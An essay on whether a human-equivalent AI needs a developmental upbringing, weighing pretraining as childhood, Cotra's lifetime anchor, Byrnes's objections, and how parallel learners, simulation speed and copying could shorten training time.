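A language model without a body can help a simulated body learn to move. In an internal test that Kimi describes, K3.1 Pro built a simulator for a human figure with 296 skeletal parts and 402 muscle parts and trained a program to make it walk. When changing the rewards failed to improve the arm swing, K3.1 Pro ran experiments on the simulator to find the cause. The figure went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds.

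This was impressive engineering for a machine with no physical experience of walking, but the result was a poor walker. Most toddlers can cross a room, turn round and come back. The test suggests that a machine might make up for its lack of physical experience by running its own experiments in simulation, but it doesn't show that skills learned this way would be good enough for a real body in someone's home.

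### Is pretraining a childhood?

Some people accept that a machine needs a childhood and say that pretraining was the childhood of today's models. The comparison has some support from developmental science, since Cusack, Charvet and Ranzato use pretraining to explain why human infants are helpless for so long.

The comparison between AI training and childhood works best for the order of learning. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a typical sequence for an earlier Moonshot model, with joint training on text and pictures followed by reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task. A child likewise spends years learning how things and people behave before training as an electrician. In both cases, somebody else pays for the general stage, which looks unproductive at the time but makes the specialised stage much shorter.

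The comparison between pretraining and childhood fails in at least three ways, one of which is that a model in pretraining has no influence on what it sees next. Weng and colleagues made this complaint about training on prepared data. What a baby sees depends on what it does, which is why the eye trackers in Chen Yu's laboratory at the University of Texas, as Oppenheimer describes them, have two cameras pointing at the baby's eyes and only one pointing at the room. After pretraining, a model can learn from its own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked, but the developers still choose the problems.

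Nothing in pretraining corresponds to bodily growth either. An infant has to relearn how to reach as its arms get longer.

The third difference is that a child gradually becomes an adult who keeps learning, often from work, while a model normally stops learning when its developers fix its parameters.

Calling pretraining a childhood provides no evidence for the disputed claims of developmental robotics, which were about growth, care and years of upbringing. If any long period of general learning counts as a childhood, then saying that human-level AI needs one means only that it has to learn a lot of general things first, which hardly anyone in AI would disagree with.

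### Which of the four claims survive

Today's AI systems support the claim about **learning**. K3 learned about neutron stars without anyone entering the facts by hand, and systems that learn are so much more capable than the hand-coded Cyc that there is little reason to try programming an adult mind by hand.

Current AI systems show that maturation is not necessary for intellectual work that a computer can do and check, such as mathematics and programming. The learning rate usually falls during training, but a programmer can arrange this in one line of code, so it is too unlike growing up to count as maturation.

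The need for **nurture** is harder to judge. K3 learned from text without a caregiver, so not every learner needs one. But today's systems don't show that a machine can do without human teaching, because the text they learn from is full of it and people designed many of their practice problems. AlphaGo Zero needed none of this, but it learned only a game with fixed rules. A machine that reached adult competence across many subjects without any human material would be much stronger evidence that nurture is unnecessary, but no such machine exists.

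Developers train these models in months, so intellectual competence doesn't require the two-decade **duration** of human development. But they train them on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so the models don't show whether a machine could reach the same level with only as much experience as a child has.

None of this settles what a machine needs to do skilled physical work or to learn a new trade on the job. No AI system can yet do those things as a competent adult does, whether its makers raised it like an infant or trained it on recordings, so no existing system refutes the claims that a machine needs growth and personal care to reach that level. A robot trained without either would refute them if it could join a plumber for a few months, learn from ordinary instruction and then work alone.

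## How long would it take to train a human-equivalent system?

Giving a machine years of experience doesn't have to take years, and the computation required is separate from both the amount of experience and the training time. A person reading four words a second, day and night, would take about 200,000 years to read the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, but AI companies train such models in months.

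A shortage of experience can delay training even when computation is plentiful, because a company may still have to wait for a robot to finish physical tasks such as sweeping a floor.

### The view that time can't be saved

Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a science-fiction novella, makes the case for a slow upbringing. Its characters raise "digients", digital beings that live in a virtual world and sometimes borrow robot bodies. Ana, who has spent years raising one called Jax, tries to interest a robot company in beings like him, but the company thinks they take too long. Ana believes "there are no shortcuts" because "experience is algorithmically incompressible", so the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce. In *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, James Yeh describes the story's idea: it takes at least twenty years of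 steady effort to "make a useful person".

In computing, data are incompressible if no program shorter than the data can reproduce them. Incompressibility limits how short a description of the data can be, but not how fast a machine can process them. For example, a computer can quickly copy a file of truly random numbers, although the file can't be compressed. So even if Ana is right that a digient needs all twenty years of experience, it might be able to live through them quickly.

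Jax has to develop in real time because he needs human company. Ana tells the robot company that a large enough population of digients could raise one another at "hothouse speeds" without going feral, although she isn't confident that this would produce the geniuses the company wants. Another company in the story expects to run digients faster than real time while they learn among themselves. Chiang's figure of twenty years therefore depends on the claim about nurture and on the assumption that only people can provide it.

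### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model might not be human-equivalent, since it could transform the economy while lacking some human abilities, such as repairing a tap.

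One of Cotra's estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years, which Cotra takes as the age when an intelligent person becomes most productive. Stopping at 18 would reduce the total only to about 6 × 10²³. The figure for the brain's speed is much less certain. It comes from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who considered a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. The total could therefore be between 10²² and 10²⁶.

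Cotra doubted that 10²⁴ would be enough, and raised the median by a factor of about 1,000, to 10²⁷. There were several reasons:

- AI systems had needed far more experience than a person gets. Cotra put GPT-3 at about 100 human lifetimes, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 at 200, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, at 10,000.
- A larger network needs more computation for each second of experience, and usually more seconds of experience as well.
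- Manufactured objects tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts.
- Babies may be born with useful priors, and giving a machine the same priors could take extra computation.

Cotra says the factor of 1,000 was chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI incorrectly gives the median as 10²⁸, but Cotra's document gives a 50% chance that 1,000 times the brain's lifetime total would be enough, if the lifetime anchor is the right comparison.

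Cotra thought that as much computation as a human brain does in growing up probably wasn't enough to train a transformative model, and gave the estimate based on it a weight of only 5%. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if ten or even a thousand times as much computation could produce a transformative model, some rich company would already have paid for it. Cotra ruled out totals below AlphaStar's and marked down those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which removed about 30% of the estimate's probability. Cotra gave the most weight to estimates based on how neural networks scale, which had medians between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

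### Did Cotra count the same inefficiency twice?

Steven Byrnes, who thinks that researchers have yet to discover how the brain learns, takes the lifetime anchor much more seriously. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) assumes, for the sake of argument, that the brain's learning algorithm is very different from those of today's networks, and that people will eventually understand it. On that assumption, it doesn't matter how much experience AlphaStar needed, because a machine using the brain's algorithm should need about as much as a person. It also doesn't matter that no company had trained such a machine by 2020, because nobody can run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered.

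Byrnes also objects to the comparison with manufactured objects. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already describes how much work a computer would have to do to match a brain. Byrnes estimated that a computer working at that rate would use about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Anyone who then multiplied by another 1,000, on the grounds that human inventions are less efficient than natural ones, would be counting the same inefficiency twice. (The electricity estimate has dated badly. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can reach about 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP per second on 700 watts.)

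Byrnes expects the right factor to be well below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator to do it. Similarly, engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly instead of simulating nerve cells.

The objection about double counting is convincing, but it removes only one of Cotra's reasons. The most important reason, that known methods need far more experience than people do, holds until somebody finds a better method. The figure of 10²⁴ is best understood as a guess about a learning algorithm that nobody has yet, while Cotra's 10²⁷ is a guess about the algorithms of 2020, which have since improved a great deal.

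### What training runs use now

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than 100 times the lifetime anchor and less than a tenth of Cotra's adjusted median. DeepSeek's V4-Pro seems to have used even less. Its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per word fragment, counting only the parameters in use for each fragment.

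These models can do much of the intellectual work that adults do, so for that kind of work the lifetime anchor has turned out to be a better guide than its 5% weight suggested. Better algorithms account for much of this progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent capability gains came from algorithms, not just more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

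The figure doesn't show that 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for a human-equivalent system, because none of these models can do skilled physical work or learn a new job as reliably as an adult can. The figure also covers only "most" of the models, and in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

The similar amount of computation also does not mean that these models learn as people do. In training, V4-Pro performs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each word fragment. Cotra estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP in one second, enough time to read three or four words. The brain does much more computation on each piece of data but learns from far less data, and the totals happen to be within a factor of about ten of each other.

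In any case, the computation itself no longer takes very long. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and can divide the work among them perfectly:

| Total computation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (lifetime anchor) | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (more than most 2026 Claude models used) | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Cotra's adjusted median) | 289 days |

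Assuming the work divides perfectly is optimistic. A machine that learns by acting also has to get its experience somewhere, and no kitchen can provide 32 years of cooking in seven hours.

### Thirty years in 140 days

Byrnes based a more cautious estimate on AlphaStar, which trained for 14 days and used 10²³ FLOP. The lifetime anchor is ten times as large, so the same equipment would take 140 days to simulate a 30-year upbringing, processing nearly 80 seconds of experience every second.

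The training time to start from is uncertain. DeepMind reported 14 days of training for the version of AlphaStar it announced in January 2019, and 44 days for the stronger version it published that October. If the 10²³ FLOP figure is for the later version, the same calculation gives 440 days.

The estimate also assumes that a brain-like algorithm would need no more computation than a brain, and that engineers could spread it over as many chips as AlphaStar used. Byrnes examines the second assumption most closely. If each chip simulates one piece of a brain, it must repeatedly wait for signals from the others. In 2015, the research project AI Impacts compared how many signals per second brains and supercomputers can pass around a network. By that measure, the best supercomputers could not quite run a brain in real time, so simulating a 30-year upbringing would take more than 30 years.

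Byrnes replies that most connections in the brain are short, so most signals would stay inside one chip. By a rough calculation, only about one in a thousand would have to travel between chips. He adds that chips are about ten million times faster than nerve cells, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, their system could still run 100 times faster than it. These arguments are rough, and Byrnes claims only that fast training is plausible, meaning more than 25% likely. But they make it hard to believe that processing speed alone would limit a machine to learning at human speed.

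The 140-day estimate depends on supplying the learner with 80 seconds of useful experience every second. Books, videos and simulators can do this, but a person teaching it to make dumplings in real time can't.

### Dividing up a childhood

Developers can shorten an upbringing by speeding it up or by sharing it among many learners. A simple formula combines the two:

T = E(s + (1 − s)/n)/k

T is the wall-clock time and E is the amount of experience needed. A share s of that experience has to come in sequence, because each part depends on what the learner did before. The rest can be divided among n learners that pool what they learn. Everything runs at k times the speed of ordinary life.

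As an illustration, suppose a machine needs 18 years of experience, a tenth of which has to come in sequence, and that 1,000 learners share the rest. At normal speed:

T = 18 × (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) = 1.8 years

If everything runs ten times faster, the upbringing takes 66 days. This is not a forecast, because nobody has measured s for anything like a childhood, and the answer depends heavily on it. With 18 years of experience and 1,000 learners, the formula gives:

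| Share that must come in sequence | Time at normal speed | Time at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 years | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 11 months |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 66 days |
| 1% | 72 days | 7 days |

Adding learners soon helps very little. If a tenth of the experience has to come in sequence, even a million learners can't cut the time to less than a tenth of what one learner would need. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 saves only about two months. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be divided limits how much extra processors can help.

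The formula also implies that poor sample efficiency would matter mainly if the extra experience had to come in sequence. If a machine needed 180 years of experience instead of 18, and a tenth still had to come in sequence, the upbringing would take about 18 years at normal speed. But it would take just under two years if all the extra experience were practice that learners could share, such as attempts to hold a spoon made on a thousand robot arms at once.

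### Can a thousand learners share one childhood?

AlphaStar is close to the ideal case. DeepMind ran thousands of games at the same time, and each learner trained on the results of many of them. In 14 days, a single learner went through up to 200 years of play, more than 5,000 times faster than real time. The games were easy to share because they all followed the same rules and each ended in a clear result. AlphaStar still needed the 14 days, partly because it learned by playing against earlier versions of itself and couldn't practise against a strong opponent until one of those versions had become strong.

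Physical robots have begun to pool experience too. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots send records of their attempts to a shared learning program. The program improves one set of skills and sends it back to all of them, so further improvement doesn't depend on people recording new demonstrations. *SOP* (2026) reports that after three hours, a single robot succeeded 80.5% of the time, while four robots learning together succeeded 92.5%. Learning time fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

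That is encouraging, but four robots are too few to show what 1,000 would do. The robots in both projects also started with general models already trained on other data, and they were improving skills rather than growing up. The experiments therefore give no estimate of s for a whole upbringing.

Some experience can't be divided among many robots because its results take time to appear. If 1,000 robots each run a café for one day, they collect nearly three years of experience, but only of first days, so none of them learns whether a customer it was rude to comes back the next month.

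Cotra's "effective horizon length" is roughly how much experience a learner needs to tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. For grammar it may be a word or two, while for planning a long project it could be months or years. If a skill has a horizon of six months and the learner has to correct its approach ten times, learning the skill takes five years at normal speed, no matter how many other learners help.

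Cotra considered the horizon length the biggest uncertainty in the forecast. Breaking a long task into parts, or having a person judge the work early, might shorten the horizon. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether human-level AI needs horizons of years, since most human projects are shorter or consist of shorter tasks. This seems right for most jobs, but less obviously so for judgement that people gain by seeing how their decisions turn out over years, such as knowing which repairs will last three winters.

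### What can't be hurried

A simulated game can run as fast as the chips allow, but a cup falling from a table takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, and a pan of water takes minutes to boil. A robot arm can move faster than a human one, but only until it spills the soup or hurts somebody. For practice in the physical world, k can't be much more than 1.

A machine gains a little time by not sleeping. The 80,000 hours that a 16-year-old has spent awake equal about nine years of continuous running, if the robot rarely has to stop for charging or repairs.

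Simulators offer much larger gains when they are accurate enough. They have worked well for walking, but less well for tasks such as kneading dough or pulling a tangled cable out of a drawer, where small errors in friction or stiffness change the outcome. A robot that practises faster in an inaccurate simulator also picks up bad habits faster.

Relying on human teachers limits how fast robots can learn more strictly than how many can learn at once. A company that wanted a teacher for each of 1,000 robots could hire 1,000 people, which would be expensive, but many large organisations employ more. However much they were paid, though, those teachers couldn't explain things ten times faster to a robot that thinks ten times faster. If nurture has to come from people, developers can increase the number of learners (n) but not the speed of learning (k). Language models could act as faster tutors,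 at least for lessons that don't need a pair of hands.

Most upbringings would mix fast and slow experience, which a single value of k doesn't show. If only 5% of the 18 years has to happen in sequence, face to face with people, training would take nearly 11 months even if the other 95% took no time.

Byrnes considers a worse case, in which a robot has to spend tens of thousands of consecutive hours handling objects and talking to people. Twenty thousand hours is more than two years of nonstop running. He thinks this scenario is highly unlikely and expects programmers to rely on videos, books and virtual worlds, with a little real-world practice at the end. He supports this by noting that people quickly learn to get around in virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world.

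The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person entering a virtual kitchen moves to a simpler world and can ignore whatever is missing. A robot that moves from a virtual kitchen to a real one has to learn about everything the programmers left out, such as grease, steam and drawers that stick. That probably takes much longer for some skills than for others, and nobody has tried it for the full range of adult skills.

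### One upbringing for every copy

Copying would make a slow upbringing much less of an obstacle, as Weng and colleagues foresaw. Ana, who insists that the first digient needs twenty years, accepts that people could then copy it without limit. If a company spent 18 years raising one robot and made a million copies, the upbringing would come to less than ten minutes per robot.

Developers can also save copies of a system partway through training. Suppose that general education takes 15 years and learning a trade takes another three. Raising ten robots separately for ten trades would take 180 robot-years. Raising one robot for 15 years, then training ten copies of it in different trades, would take 45 robot-years, and all ten would be trained by year 18.

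Copying reproduces faults as well as skills, though. In Chiang's novella, Talbot trains a digient named Andro to be an excellent personal assistant. A software company wants to sell copies, but every copy is devoted to Talbot and refuses to work for anyone else. The company has to retrain earlier saved versions, and it takes several years to raise an Andro that will accept a new owner. It then sells hundreds of thousands. The problem is realistic, because a robot raised for years in one household could easily come to depend on that family's habits, and its makers might discover this only when a copy arrived in another home.

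Copying also doesn't make the first robot ready any sooner. A company that can wait might not mind, but researchers still looking for a design that works have to wait for each attempt to finish training.

### How many childhoods would research need?

If researchers followed Turing's plan of trying one child machine after another and needed five full upbringings, the work would take 90 years at 18 years per upbringing, nine years at 1.8 years, and less than a year at 66 days. They could raise five designs at once, but then no design would benefit from what went wrong with the others.

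Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs to be enough, along with many smaller studies. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller experiments. Researchers may also be able to repair a half-trained system instead of starting again. He therefore thinks it plausible that waiting for training runs would add less than five years to the development of transformative AI.

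GPT-3 may be a misleading example because language models' loss falls along a smooth curve, so small models predict the performance of large ones well. Nobody has found a comparable curve for systems that have to be raised, and some of their faults might appear only late. In the novella, owners give their digients school tests after years of raising them and find that half of one breed has stopped improving, possibly because of a quirk in its design. No short experiment would have revealed that they would stop improving. If real systems had faults like this, researchers would need more full runs than Byrnes expects, and would learn from each one only near its end.

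Progress elsewhere can also overtake a long training run. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of Cotra's error about timing to algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a run that started 1.8 years ago uses methods that need about seven times as much computation as the newest ones. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that a run started later, with better chips and methods, would usually outperform one lasting more than about 15 months.

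Their reasoning applies when computation is the bottleneck. If a robot has to wait for customers to come back or for a person to finish a lesson, a better chip won't shorten its training, so there is less to gain by starting later. A better algorithm would help only if it reduced the amount of experience the robot must have in sequence. But the robot's makers would still have to keep its body and software working while everyone else moved on to newer technology. Yeh quotes Chiang's remark that Apple had released ten versions of the iPhone during the life of one cat. In the novella, the virtual world that Jax grew up in shuts down before he is an adult, and his software won't run on its replacement.
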